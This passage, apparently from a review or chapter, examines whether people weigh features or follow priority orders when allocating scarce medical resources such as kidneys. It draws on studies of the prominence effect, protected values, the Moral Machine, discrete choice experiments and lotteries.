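If people had chosen at random between the projects they called equal, all the figures in the last two columns would be close to 50. They were close to 50 when the projects differed only in name, with 47 per cent choosing one and 53 per cent the other. The first study gave similar results for all six comparisons. The two studies differed more on a seventh comparison, about saving patients who would otherwise certainly die. In the first study, 79 per cent chose to prevent certain deaths, compared with 46 per cent in the second.

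Nearly everyone gave equal value to men and women in the matching task, yet more than four in five then chose to treat the women. Almost all the kidney interviewees volunteered that gender should play no part in allocation, but they might also have chosen the women. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, examined the gender effect as part of ten studies with 9,187 participants, and again found a preference for helping women only when people were forced to choose.

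These choices could reflect a strict priority order, with age or nationality above the number of lives saved. Someone with such an order could not complete the matching task, however. If she always put children first, no number of adults would be as good as 100 children. Participants in the second study could write zero if they thought matching was impossible. The comparison between children and adults includes 424 of the 435 people, so at most 11 seem to have done this. For existing and future patients the figure is 375, so up to 60 people could have had an absolute preference.

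The number of patients also affected the choices. In every row of the table, the share choosing the favoured side is lower in the last column, where choosing it meant helping fewer people. The drop is largest for side effects, from 97 to 59 per cent. The columns contain different respondents, but those in the last one had valued the favoured side more highly, so they should have been more willing to choose it. If everyone had decided by the prominent feature alone, the share would not have dropped.

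A person who weighs features could also show the prominence effect. She might judge the projects equal and then let the more important feature break the tie. Or she might have given a number in the matching task that didn't reflect her weights. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that participants may have started from the 100 patients they were shown and adjusted too little. If someone thinks that 100 children are worth 300 adults but writes 150, her later choice of the children follows from her weights.

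### How strong the prominence effect is

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, tested whether professionals show the same pattern. Participants compared two cancer treatments that differed only in risk and cost. One killed 1 per cent of patients during treatment and cost a million Swedish kronor per patient. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. A second scenario involved a back treatment with a 2 per cent risk of paralysis. Later in the survey, participants chose between the treatments at the costs they had given.

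Among members of the Swedish public, 90 per cent chose the safer treatment for cancer and 94 per cent for the back condition. Among researchers, clinicians and managers from an international society for health priorities, the figures were 81 and 86 per cent. Experience with these decisions may therefore weaken the effect, though most experts still showed it.

These percentages are weak evidence that safety is a very powerful feature, because participants were choosing between options they had just called equal. Even a slight extra emphasis on safety is enough to decide such a choice. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how many people show the effect, not how strongly it affects them. They suggest finding out how much more the safe treatment would have to cost before someone changed her mind. Someone who never did would have a priority order, while someone who changed her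 mind at a price 10 per cent higher would be weighing features, with weights that depend a little on how the question is asked.

The researchers also had to leave out many answers, because only 660 of the 1,217 members of the public gave the safer cancer treatment a higher cost than the risky one. Persson and colleagues think most of the others were protesting against the question. Some may have refused to put a price on safety, in which case the analysis dropped the people most likely to give it absolute priority. The safe option also always had a risk of zero, which may be especially attractive, so a choice between risks of 1 and 2 per cent might produce a weaker effect.

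Psychologists disagree about why prominence matters more in choice. Slovic argues that people want to be able to justify a choice, and that picking the option that is better on the most important feature is easy to defend. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found the effect in choices and in judgments of how strongly people preferred an option. It attributes the effect to a difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks: filling in a number forces people to think about amounts, while choosing lets them reason in terms of better and worse. According to *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, people give the prominent feature more weight when they aim to tell options apart than when they aim to make them equal.

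Under any of these explanations, the task affects the weights that researchers find. Kidney surveys almost always ask people to choose, so their results should show more weight on the most important feature than results from a matching task would. It isn't obvious which task comes closer to people's real judgment. Matching makes people think about amounts, but many find it confusing, and choosing is closer to what a hospital with one kidney has to do.

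The experiments give little support to longer priority orders. The options usually differed on only two features, so the experiments show at most that one feature took priority over the other. They can't show whether someone who finds two kidney patients equal on years of life would next compare dependents and then waiting time, or would start weighing the remaining features together. Cousins and colleagues cite the same research to support a rule that chooses between patients by the most prominent feature on which they still differ. The evidence that people use such a rule is stronger for close decisions than for all decisions.

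### Values that people say they would never trade

Some people say that certain values are absolute. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) called these protected values, meaning values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. For example, someone might hold that nobody should sell a kidney, however much good the sale would do. In a weighted model, such a value would need an infinite weight.

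Baron and Spranca argued that protected values come from rules about what one may do rather than from a ranking of outcomes. They found that people who refuse trade-offs tend to see a small violation as just as wrong as a large one, and to care more about their own involvement than about the total harm. Both tendencies distinguish a protected value from lexical priority. Someone who ranks saving lives above everything else wants to save as many as possible and would accept one wrongful death to prevent two, while someone with a protected value against killing may refuse.

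People can also refuse to trade as a way of showing what kind of person they are. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. This is a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money. Participants judged the administrator more harshly if he had thought about it for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. In another version, he had one liver and two dying boys, and participants thought better of him if he took his time. Tetlock and colleagues called this a tragic trade-off, because both options involved something sacred.

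Choosing between two kidney patients is a tragic trade-off. Lives are at stake whichever patient is chosen, so weighing years of life against dependents need not seem indecent in the way that weighing a life against money does. Research on taboo trade-offs therefore gives little reason to expect people to refuse to weigh such features. That research is more relevant to features that people think a committee should not consider at all, such as wealth.

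Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold values they call absolute. Many would accept a trade-off if the harm was small or unlikely enough. Asking people to think of counterexamples also led many to withdraw the claim that the value was absolute. A kidney interview could include a similar test. If someone says years of life always come first, the interviewer could ask them to choose between a patient who would gain one extra week and another who has three young children.

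A person who gives way in such a case has made too sweeping a statement, but she doesn't necessarily weigh features. She might add an exception for small gaps, as P4 did, and otherwise keep to her order. Some people may also give way only because the question shows that the interviewer expects them to. People gave way on many of their declarations but not all, so a few may mean exactly what they say.

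Limits on trade-offs may be more common than absolute priorities. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2022) asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK about dilemmas in setting health priorities. When the groups of patients were the same size, 44 per cent did not always put the more severely ill first. Most of those who always did rejected unlimited aggregation, the view that small burdens on enough people can always outweigh a very large burden on one person. Someone can consistently hold that no number of headaches outweighs a death and still weigh one serious illness against another. Her judgment is compensatory for similar burdens but not for very unequal ones, so neither a single set of weights nor a single priority order describes it well.

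### The case for simple heuristics in moral behaviour

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), Gigerenzer argued that much moral behaviour rests on simple heuristics rather than on general moral principles or on calculating which action is best. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. One of Gigerenzer's examples is that far more people are registered organ donors in countries where everyone is a donor unless they opt out than in countries where people have to sign up. People in both kinds of country may be following the same rule, "if there is a default, do nothing about it", which would produce this difference even if their values were the same.

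Gigerenzer has also drawn on Mandeep Dhami's research on bail decisions in two London courts. Magistrates are supposed to consider many facts about a defendant. Dhami found that a model with up to three questions, about what the prosecution, an earlier court and the police had wanted, predicted their decisions better than a model that weighed all the available facts. In the simple model, the first "yes" determines the decision. So people who regularly make real moral decisions with serious consequences seem to base each one on a single reason.

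However, the reasons in this model are other people's recommendations. If the police weighed the seriousness of the offence against the risk of flight, a magistrate who follows their recommendation passes on the result of that weighing. Respondents in a kidney survey have no recommendation to follow and no default. Gigerenzer's theory allows for many heuristics, and unless it specifies which one a person will use to choose between two patient profiles, it is compatible with almost any choice she makes.

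A more serious objection is that nobody can show that ignoring information does no harm in moral allocation choices. Take-the-best became known for doing well on questions with known answers, such as the sizes of cities. Researchers could calculate the validity of each cue and check that a guesser who ignored most of them still did well. Nobody has a list of the patients who really ought to have received a kidney, so researchers cannot calculate the validity of "has dependents" or show that someone who stops after comparing years of life chooses just as well as someone who considers more.

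Gigerenzer could reply that people who weigh features have no such list either, and that calculating the best outcome is a useless ideal if nobody can do it. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that more information must lead to a better moral decision. But it also removes the main argument for trusting simple heuristics and offers no replacement. A patient who does not get a kidney because the committee stopped at the first feature could reasonably ask why it ignored her children, and the committee could not answer her by citing the success of take-the-best at guessing the size of cities.

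## Evidence that people balance values, and what a good fit proves

Someone with a strict priority order never gives up any of her top value to get more of a lower one. Choices between kidney patients can't easily show whether people will make that trade, because a kidney can't be divided. The best evidence for weighing comes from problems where people can choose a compromise.

### Compromises between soldiers and civilians

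Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 US adults a dilemma about how a country should end a war it is certain to win. The country can fight the enemy's army, bomb the enemy's civilians, or do some of each. In one version, fighting alone would kill 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians. Killing 4 million civilians by bombing would end the war at once and spare almost all the soldiers. Between these two options, every four civilians killed would save about six soldiers.

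Participants chose what they felt was morally right from a list of two to seven options. Each participant answered 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, then all 21 again with a different description of who had supported the war or volunteered for it. Fifteen of the 21 versions offered a compromise, and 71 per cent of participants chose one at least once. Accidental clicks can't explain this, because 85 per cent of the people who compromised in a set of 21 did so three or more times.

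Strict priority can't explain it either. Every version allowed participants to spare all the civilians, so someone who put civilians first would always have done so. Bombing always killed fewer people than it saved, so someone who put total survivors first would always have chosen as much bombing as possible.

More surprisingly, the weighted model in its simplest form also rules out compromises. If every civilian spared adds the same amount to the score, and so does every soldier saved, then a trade that is worthwhile for the first million lives is worthwhile for the last million too. A compromise can only come out on top if further lives add less and less. The function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers has this shape. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, it was very close to

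score = (√0.61 × √c) + (√0.39 × √s)

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. The table compares it with a straight-line score, (0.61 × c) + (0.39 × s), for the version described above:

| Outcome | Straight-line score | Curved score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million civilians spared, no soldiers saved | 2.44 | 1.56 |
| 2 million civilians spared, 3 million soldiers saved | 2.39 | 2.19 |
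| No civilians spared, 6 million soldiers saved | 2.34 | 1.53 |

The compromise easily scores higher than both extremes on the curve, but on the straight line it lies between them and can't score higher than both. The fitted function is still additive, but a fixed weight per life would not accurately describe the people who compromised.

The weights also depended on how the situation was described. The weight on civilians rose from 0.61 to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Seventy-eight per cent of participants changed at least some of their answers between the two descriptions. If these people were weighing lives, the weight they gave a civilian's life changed with the situation.

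### What the consistency test rules out

We can learn little about any one person from a curve fitted to averages. If half of a group always spared every civilian and the other half spared none, the average would look like a compromise that nobody had chosen. Guzmán and colleagues therefore tested each person's answers for contradictions, using a standard from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

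Suppose a participant chooses to save 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers rather than no civilians and 7 million soldiers. In another version, she chooses to save no civilians and 6 million soldiers rather than 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. If saving more soldiers is always better when the number of civilians saved is the same, no single ranking of the options can contain both choices.

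A participant could produce up to 152 such contradictions in a set of 21 answers. Simulated people who answered at random produced a median of 61. Simulated people who copied a randomly chosen participant's answer to each version, and so reacted to the numbers as the group did, produced a median of 45. Of the real participants, between 71 and 78 per cent produced none, depending on the description of the war. Even among those who compromised, between 58 and 64 per cent produced none.

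This much consistency counts against the idea that people swing between an emotional ban on killing civilians and a calculation of lives saved. The psychologist Joshua Greene had proposed that such a ban can't be weighed against other values. He replied to the study that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that this doesn't explain why the compromises are so consistent, because no version of his theory includes a process that would make them so.

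Some inflexible rules can produce compromises that pass the test, although Guzmán and colleagues conclude that none can. Suppose someone always splits the difference, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. Apart from small effects of rounding to whole millions, her answers pass, because they match those of someone who multiplies c by s and chooses the largest product. A cutoff can also pass. Someone who follows a fixed order, first sparing at least one million civilians and then saving as many soldiers as possible, often chooses a compromise and never contradicts herself.

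These rules also weaken the argument that people could not have reasoned their way to consistent answers. According to Guzmán and colleagues, a participant would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes, but someone who splits the difference doesn't need to track any. However, at least some participants must have been doing something else, because the average share of soldiers saved rose with the number of soldiers that each civilian death would save. Someone who splits the difference would save half of the soldiers every time.

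It is also unclear how far the result applies to kidney patients. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* points out that real moral decisions seldom come with an explicit exchange rate like the one between soldiers and civilians. In the war dilemma, both values are counted in lives and participants learn how many of one they can get for the other, whereas people comparing kidney patients aren't told how many years of life a dependent is worth.

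### Dividing organs and treatment time

Ubel and Loewenstein (1996), in *Distributing scarce livers*, asked members of the public to divide a supply of organs among patients with different chances of benefiting, and to explain their decisions. In a similar survey, *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers*, prospective jurors distributed livers among groups of children with better and worse prognoses. As the difference in prognosis grew, they became less likely to divide the livers equally.

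An equal division could be a compromise between saving the most lives and giving everyone a chance, or it could follow from a rule of equal shares regardless of prognosis. If all the jurors had followed that rule unconditionally, the difference in prognosis would have had no effect. But each juror might have followed a conditional rule, such as "equal shares unless one group is much more likely to survive". If jurors disagree about what "much more likely" means, the proportion who divide equally falls gradually as the difference in prognosis grows, even though each juror switches abruptly.

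Researchers could not use the survey to tell these possibilities apart because it gave different people versions with different prognoses. They would have to show the same person a series of cases in which the gap in prognosis between the groups widens. Someone who weighs features might raise the healthier group's share from 50 per cent to 55, 60 and then 70, while someone following a conditional rule would keep it at 50 until the gap passed a threshold, then raise it sharply.

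Ahlert and Schwettmann (2017), in *Allocating health care resources*, did give the same people a series of problems. In each of 16 problems, 162 German students divided treatment time between two patients. The patients differed in their initial health, on a scale from 0 to 100, and in how much each unit of time would help them. In the first problem, patient 1 started at 40 and gained two points per unit of time. Patient 2 started at 10 and gained one. The students had 30 units to divide:

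| Time for patients 1 and 2 | Final health | Principle that it fits | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 100 and 10 | Largest total gain | 5.6% |
| 25 and 5 | 90 and 15 | None of the standard ones | 1.2% |
| 20 and 10 | 80 and 20 | Time in proportion to its effect | 11.1% |
| 15 and 15 | 70 and 25 | Equal time | 20.4% |
| 10 and 20 | 60 and 30 | Equal gains | 44.4% |
| 5 and 25 | 50 and 35 | None of the standard ones | 16.0% |
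| 0 and 30 | 40 and 40 | Equal final health | 1.2% |

To compare rules fairly, one has to allow for the fact that a vague rule is easier to satisfy than a precise one. A measure devised by the economist Reinhard Selten does this by subtraction:

predictive success = hit rate − area

The hit rate is the share of answers that agree with the rule, and the area is the share of available options that would agree with it. Ahlert and Schwettmann used the measure for other properties of the answers, but their figures can also be used to score the principles themselves. Subtracting the area from the hit rate gives 0.21 for both "leave nobody untreated" and equal gains. The first fits about 95 per cent of answers and 74 per cent of options, while the second fits 39 per cent of answers and 18 per cent of options. Maximising the total gain scores −0.11, which means it fits fewer answers than it would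 if people picked options at random.

Afterwards, most students described how they had decided. A third of these students combined two or more principles and said when they would switch between them, and about a fifth mentioned a threshold, such as bringing a patient's health up to 50. The 31 students who mentioned equal gains chose the equal-gains option 66 per cent of the time, well above the average, but only six chose it in all 16 problems. The descriptions are therefore an informative but incomplete guide to how the students chose.

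Someone who added up health points, counting every point a patient gained the same, would have given all the time to one patient, as happened with the straight-line score for soldiers and civilians. Almost nobody did this, so either health gains count for less as a patient gets more of them, or people follow a rule against leaving anyone out. Someone who chose 5 and 25 in the first problem may have been balancing equal gains against equal final health, or giving the sicker patient as much as possible while still treating the other. Ahlert and Schwettmann did not test a weighted model against the rules, so their results are clearer about which principles matter to people than about how people combine them.

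Matching people to the nearest rule can also mislead because different motives can lead to the same choices. Ahlert, Felder and Vogt (2012), in *Which patients do I treat?*, had 58 economics and medical students divide a budget among seven recipients, each of whom needed a minimum amount to benefit. The researchers compared each student's choices with four ideal types. None came closest to maximising the total payoff, while 22 came closest to serving as many recipients as possible. But the students earned a share of what recipients gained and paid a fine for each one they left out. With the smaller budget, a student who served as many recipients as possible earned 99 per cent of what a purely selfish student could earn. A student who seemed to follow a rule about helping people might therefore have been weighing money against fines.

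### Fifteen million decisions about self-driving cars

The largest data set on moral trade-offs comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car has to kill one of two groups. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths fitted weighted models to some of these decisions in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), and again with more data in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020).

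The later analysis used 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Its main starting model had 22 weights. Twenty were for kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. The other two were penalties, one for a group that was crossing illegally and one for a group that the car could save only by swerving. The model added up each group's weights and used the logistic function to turn the two totals into a probability.

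Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network with over three thousand parameters, which did not have to add up values. They used it to measure how predictable the decisions were, and then to find cases that it predicted well and the weighted model did not. Looking instead for the largest mismatches between the weighted model and the raw data would have misled them. In the most extreme case, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans, so the extreme figure was almost certainly noise.

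The comparison with the network revealed a flaw in the weighted model. In one dilemma from the 2019 analysis, a car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and can swerve to hit a cat crossing legally. Seventy-eight per cent of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80 per cent, but the weighted model predicted only 41. The weighted model applied one penalty because the woman was crossing illegally and another because the car had to swerve to save her, and together these outweighed the difference between a human and a cat.

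Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people were applying a further principle, which is to prefer humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They added it as another weighted term, along with terms for five other contrasts, such as old against young. In three further rounds they added finer contrasts and combinations of circumstances:

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
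| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Twenty characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and penalties (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added | 76.0% |
| After all four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

In the 2019 analysis, the six contrasts alone had raised accuracy from 76.3 to 77.1 per cent, when the network reached 77.4.

The final model gives some support to the view that people weigh features, since it still adds up weighted terms and a far more flexible method could hardly improve on it. But the term for humans against animals differs from the original weights because it depends on what is in both groups. It also works much like a priority, since it stops smaller considerations from adding up to outweigh a human life. Even this priority had exceptions. In a later experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other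 humans.

The 22-weight model got the majority's choice wrong in a whole class of dilemmas, yet the network beat it by only 1.2 percentage points overall. A model can be accurate on average and still be seriously wrong about how people decide, as long as the cases that reveal the mistake are rare. Agrawal and colleagues found that the network overtook the weighted models only with more than about 100,000 decisions, so a survey of one person's kidney choices could never reveal a missing principle this way.

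The results also describe a group rather than its individual members. Suppose 40 per cent of people always choose the kidney patient who gains more years of life, 35 per cent always choose the one with more dependents, and 25 per cent always choose the one who has waited longer. In the running example, where B gains more years and A is ahead on the other two features, 60 per cent choose A. If B had also waited longer, 35 per cent would. The group's support for A is the sum of the shares for the features in A's favour, so a weighted model would describe the group well even though each person considers only one feature. The Moral Machine models show which considerations influence a population and roughly how much, but not whether any particular player weighed them.

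### Weights from choices between patients

Researchers call surveys like the kidney comparisons discrete choice experiments. *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs*, the plan for one such study, rests on the usual assumption that people choose the option with the highest value. The estimated weights therefore can't be evidence that people choose this way.

*How important is social support in determining patients' suitability for transplantation?* reports an experiment of this kind in which 584 US transplant clinicians each chose between two hypothetical patients for a kidney transplant. Having social support multiplied a patient's odds of selection by 1.68, always following medical instructions by 1.64, and a life expectancy of 15 years with the transplant by 1.61. In a weighted model, these effects combine. A patient who follows instructions and has the longer life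 expectancy but lacks social support would have odds of (1.64 × 1.61) / 1.68, or about 1.57 to 1 (a 61 per cent chance), against a patient for whom all three are reversed.

These similar figures are averages across clinicians who disagreed. Social support was the most influential feature for clinicians who were concerned about wasting organs, and the least influential for those who were concerned about fairness. The averages could also be similar if each clinician decided by a single feature, so they don't show that individual clinicians balance the three considerations.

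*Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 908 kidney patients, 113 health professionals and smaller groups of carers and donors in the UK. It expressed the weight of each feature in years of waiting. For the professionals, one more dependent was worth about a year and a half of waiting, and being a year younger was worth about half a year. Having a moderate rather than a severe life-shortening disease was worth 19 years.

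No patient in the survey had waited more than ten years, so if two patients differed only in waiting time and this disease, the professionals' weights would always favour the healthier one, as a priority order would. The figure of 19 years also assumes that every year of waiting counts equally, which the survey could not test beyond ten years. Clark and colleagues chose their pairs to estimate each feature's separate contribution, so the survey was not designed to detect interactions between features.

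Their main model correctly predicted 63 per cent of the choices, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This accuracy is too low to show that people weigh features. It does not show that they follow rules either, because the model used group averages, and disagreement within a group could also have lowered its accuracy.

### Why a weighted model fits people who do not weigh

Even if a weighted model predicted 90 per cent of one person's choices, this would be weak evidence that she weighs features. The model could reproduce her judgments without sharing the structure of her thinking. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such a model a "paramorphic representation" of a judgment. He borrowed the term from mineralogy, in which two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

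Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained in 1974 that weighted models do so well mainly because, in many problems, each feature counts in only one direction. For example, more years of life never count against a patient, whichever process the chooser uses. A weighted sum and a priority order therefore agree whenever the important features favour the same patient, and often when they don't.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose someone always decides by the first of three features, and that the differences between patients on each feature follow a bell curve with the same spread. The table shows how often a weighted sum would favour the patient she chooses:

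| Weights on the three features | Features unrelated | Features correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 2, 1, 1 | 80% | 86% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 86% | 89% |

Even equal weights agree with her most of the time. Correlation between features raises the agreement, because a patient who is ahead on the first feature is usually ahead on the others too, so it matters less which features the model counts. Survey designers can avoid correlations by choosing the profiles, but records of real patients will contain them. The weights in the table are also not fitted to her answers, and fitting them would raise the agreement further, up to a perfect match when some set of weights can reproduce her priority order.

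In a 1979 article on what he called improper linear models, Dawes reported that models with randomly chosen weights had predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than human judges had, as long as each weight had the right sign. If almost any sensible weights predict well, a model's accuracy is poor evidence that people use a particular set of weights, or that they use weights at all.

Noise makes the accounts even harder to tell apart. If the person who decides by the first feature gives the opposite answer a quarter of the time, through carelessness or doubt, a model of her true rule predicts 75 per cent of her answers. A weighted model that agrees with the rule in 86 per cent of pairs predicts 68 per cent. The gap between the models shrinks from 14 percentage points to 7, or about four answers in a survey of sixty pairs, which is too few to rule out chance.

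The objection applies equally to rules. A good fit supports an account only to the extent that its rivals would have fitted worse. Someone who gives three unrelated features weights of 3, 1 and 1 makes the same choice as a one-feature rule in 86 per cent of pairs, so a researcher could easily conclude that she ignores the other two features. Mandeep Dhami's finding that a few yes-or-no questions predict magistrates' bail decisions is open to the same doubt.

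### Comparisons that separate the accounts

Researchers can therefore learn more from a few pairs on which the accounts disagree than from many on which they agree. In one such pair, one patient has a tiny advantage on the top feature and the other has large advantages on everything else. Choosing the first patient points to a strict priority order. Random profiles rarely produce such a pair. With three unrelated features that vary as in the table above, the patients in only about one pair in two hundred differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation on the first feature and by more than one standard deviation in the other direction on both of the others.

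Three pairs are enough to separate four simple ways of deciding. Each cell gives years of life gained, number of dependents and years waited:

| Pair | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 3, 9 | 11, 0, 1 |
| Second | 10, 3, 9 | 20, 0, 1 |
| Third | 10, 1, 4 | 30, 0, 3 |

With the invented weights from the running example, the predictions are:

| Way of deciding | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
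|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted model | A (97%) | A (93%) | B (74%) |
| Strict priority for years of life | B | B | B |
| Priority for years of life, ignoring gaps of five years or less | A | B | B |
| Tally | A | A | A |

The first pair can't distinguish a weigher from someone who, like participant P4, ignores small gaps in years of life. The second pair distinguishes them only if the weigher's weights are roughly the invented ones. A weigher who valued each year of life at 0.5 instead of 0.1 would choose A, B and B, as would someone who ignores small gaps.

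To separate these two, a researcher has to find the gap in years of life at which a person switches to B, and then see whether it changes when A's other advantages change. In the first two pairs, A's extra dependents and longer wait are worth 3.6 points, so the weigher who values a year at 0.5 points switches to B when B gains more than 7.2 extra years. If A had one dependent instead of three, she would switch at 4 years. Someone who ignores gaps of up to five years and otherwise goes by years of life would switch just above five in both cases, because A's other advantages don't affect which gaps she ignores.

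Researchers would need to repeat each pair, or use several like it, because a single surprising answer could be a mistake. They would also need to mix these pairs with ordinary ones, because a person who sees one extreme case after another may notice what the test is about and start making exceptions to a rule she had followed until then.

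## Ties, random choice and answers that change

These tests require repeating a pair of patients, which creates a problem because people do not always give the same answer twice. Someone who picks A half the time may have no preference between the patients. But there are several ways to have no preference, and if the survey makes her pick a patient, her answers don't show which one applies.

### Four ways to be undecided

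Suppose patient B in the running example would gain 21 years of life instead of 20, and four people say they can't decide between A and B. The first is the weigher with the invented weights, who gives both patients a score of 2.55. The second slightly favours A, but thinks the difference is too small to settle who gets a kidney. The third sees that A has someone to look after and that B would live longer, but has no common scale for comparing these two facts. The fourth thinks nobody should rank patients by such facts.

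Philosophers use small improvements to test whether two options are equal. If A and B are equal, adding one month of life to A should break the tie. If it doesn't, they were not equal. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang used this kind of argument to defend the view that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She called such things "on a par".

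A second question, about A with and without the extra month, separates the remaining cases:

| Why she is undecided | A with an extra month, or A without it? | A with an extra month, or B? |
|---|---|---|
| The patients have equal scores | A with the month | A |
| The difference is too small to count | Still undecided | Still undecided |
| She can't compare the patients' advantages | A with the month | Still undecided |
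| She refuses to rank patients | Refuses | Refuses |

Making the benefit to one patient much larger distinguishes a person who ignores small differences from one who refuses to rank the patients. If patient A would gain thirty years, only the person who refuses to rank would still not choose. *Indecision Modeling* applies Chang's idea of parity to cases where the difference is too small to notice. This is misleading, because two patients can be on a par and still differ a great deal.

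One objection to the test is that people may have a definite ranking without knowing it. A person who is unsure whether B is slightly better or slightly worse than A will not learn the answer from an extra month, so she will respond like someone who can't compare the two. Chang replied that people can be undecided in the same way about matters over which they have authority, such as whether they prefer the taste of a cup of coffee or a cup of tea. The reply is less convincing for kidney patients, since few people would claim such authority over who deserves a transplant.

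The test also depends on asking people directly. Under the logistic choice rule, an extra month raises the weigher's probability of choosing A from 50 to 50.2 per cent. A researcher would need several hundred thousand answers to detect that change from choices alone.

### Minor features and coin flips

Keswani and colleagues do not report that any of their twenty interviewees chose at random. Those who settled a tie used a feature, such as waiting time or years of life. However, the interviewer asked them to choose one of the two patients and explain why, so they had little opportunity to choose at random.

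Breaking a tie with a coin gives each patient an even chance, while breaking it with a minor feature favours the same patient every time. *Indecision Modeling* describes two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin preferred to do so. A model fitted to the forced choices would therefore give a large weight to a difference of one drink a week, although most people apparently did not think it should decide who gets a kidney.

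In the first of the paper's two experiments, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of fifteen pairs, and another 62 could choose a patient or flip a coin. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people without the coin option chose the same patient. Of the 62 people with the option, 22 chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped the coin.

If people chose the coin flip only when they had no preference, their votes could be split evenly between the two patients. Splitting them this way gives the more popular patients 77 per cent of the votes across all fifteen pairs, compared with 83 per cent when people had to choose. Discarding the coin flips gives 89 per cent. Both figures differed from the 83 per cent by a statistically significant amount, but the test probably overstated the certainty because it treated each person's fifteen votes as independent.

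These figures also suggest that, without the option of a coin, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have been votes for the more popular patient, if the two groups were otherwise alike. Many people who flipped a coin therefore seem to have preferred one of the patients, but not strongly enough to want that preference to decide the matter.

### Whether a lottery is fair

The philosopher John Broome defends lotteries on grounds of fairness, not indecision. He argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a committee can't satisfy both, but it can give them an equal chance of getting it. In his view, that chance partly satisfies each patient's claim, whereas choosing one patient by a trivial feature does nothing to satisfy the other's.

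Critics object that a chance of a kidney is not a share of one. A patient who loses the draw is as badly off as if the committee had never considered her, so it is unclear how the draw has partly satisfied her claim. A defender can answer that the committee at least did not treat her claim as worth less than the other patient's. Whichever side is right, someone who accepts Broome's argument may flip a coin because she thinks the two claims are equal, even if she personally has a slight preference for one patient.

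However, many people dislike lotteries. In *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people often reject a coin toss even when they agree that no argument favours either option. Resistance was especially strong in matters of life and death, even among people who thought everyone should have the same chance of being saved. People also objected more to using an actual coin than to the principle of choosing at random.

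Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland, including lay people, general practitioners and medical students. Participants rated the fairness of nine ways to allocate 100 donor kidneys among 500 patients. Among lay people, 83.8 per cent considered it fair to put the sickest first, and 69.5 per cent considered it fair to go by the waiting list. Lay people and general practitioners considered a lottery very unfair.

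The question was about a lottery among all 500 patients, regardless of how sick they were or how long they had waited. Someone could reject that and still want to draw lots between two patients with equal claims. 72.6 per cent of the general practitioners approved of a combination of youngest first, prognosis and drawing lots. They may have approved because of the first two criteria, but they still accepted drawing lots as part of the combination.

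Krütli and colleagues compared their results with the views of Govind Persad and colleagues rather than surveying ethicists. Persad and colleagues accept lotteries as one fair principle among several but reject waiting lists and putting the sickest first, the two principles that lay people rated highest. Under Swiss law, features also take priority over chance in breaking ties. If two patients are equal on urgency and expected benefit, the next criteria are waiting time and tissue match.

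Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, had 1,998 people in North America and Europe decide which of two patients should get the only ventilator. In the last five of ten pairs, participants could leave the choice to chance. They did so in 20.3 per cent of those pairs, and 61.6 per cent of participants did so at least once. Yet when participants rated the fairness of eight procedures in general, on a scale from 1 to 6, they gave random selection the lowest average rating, 2.4.

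The patients' eight features varied at random, and chance of survival and age influenced people's choices the most. Two patients would have been the same in both in only about 11 per cent of pairs. People left the decision to chance almost twice as often, so at least some did so when the patients differed in one or both of these features. They may have seen a conflict between the features or thought the difference too small. Some may have refused to rank the patients, though anyone who refused consistently would have left all five decisions to chance.

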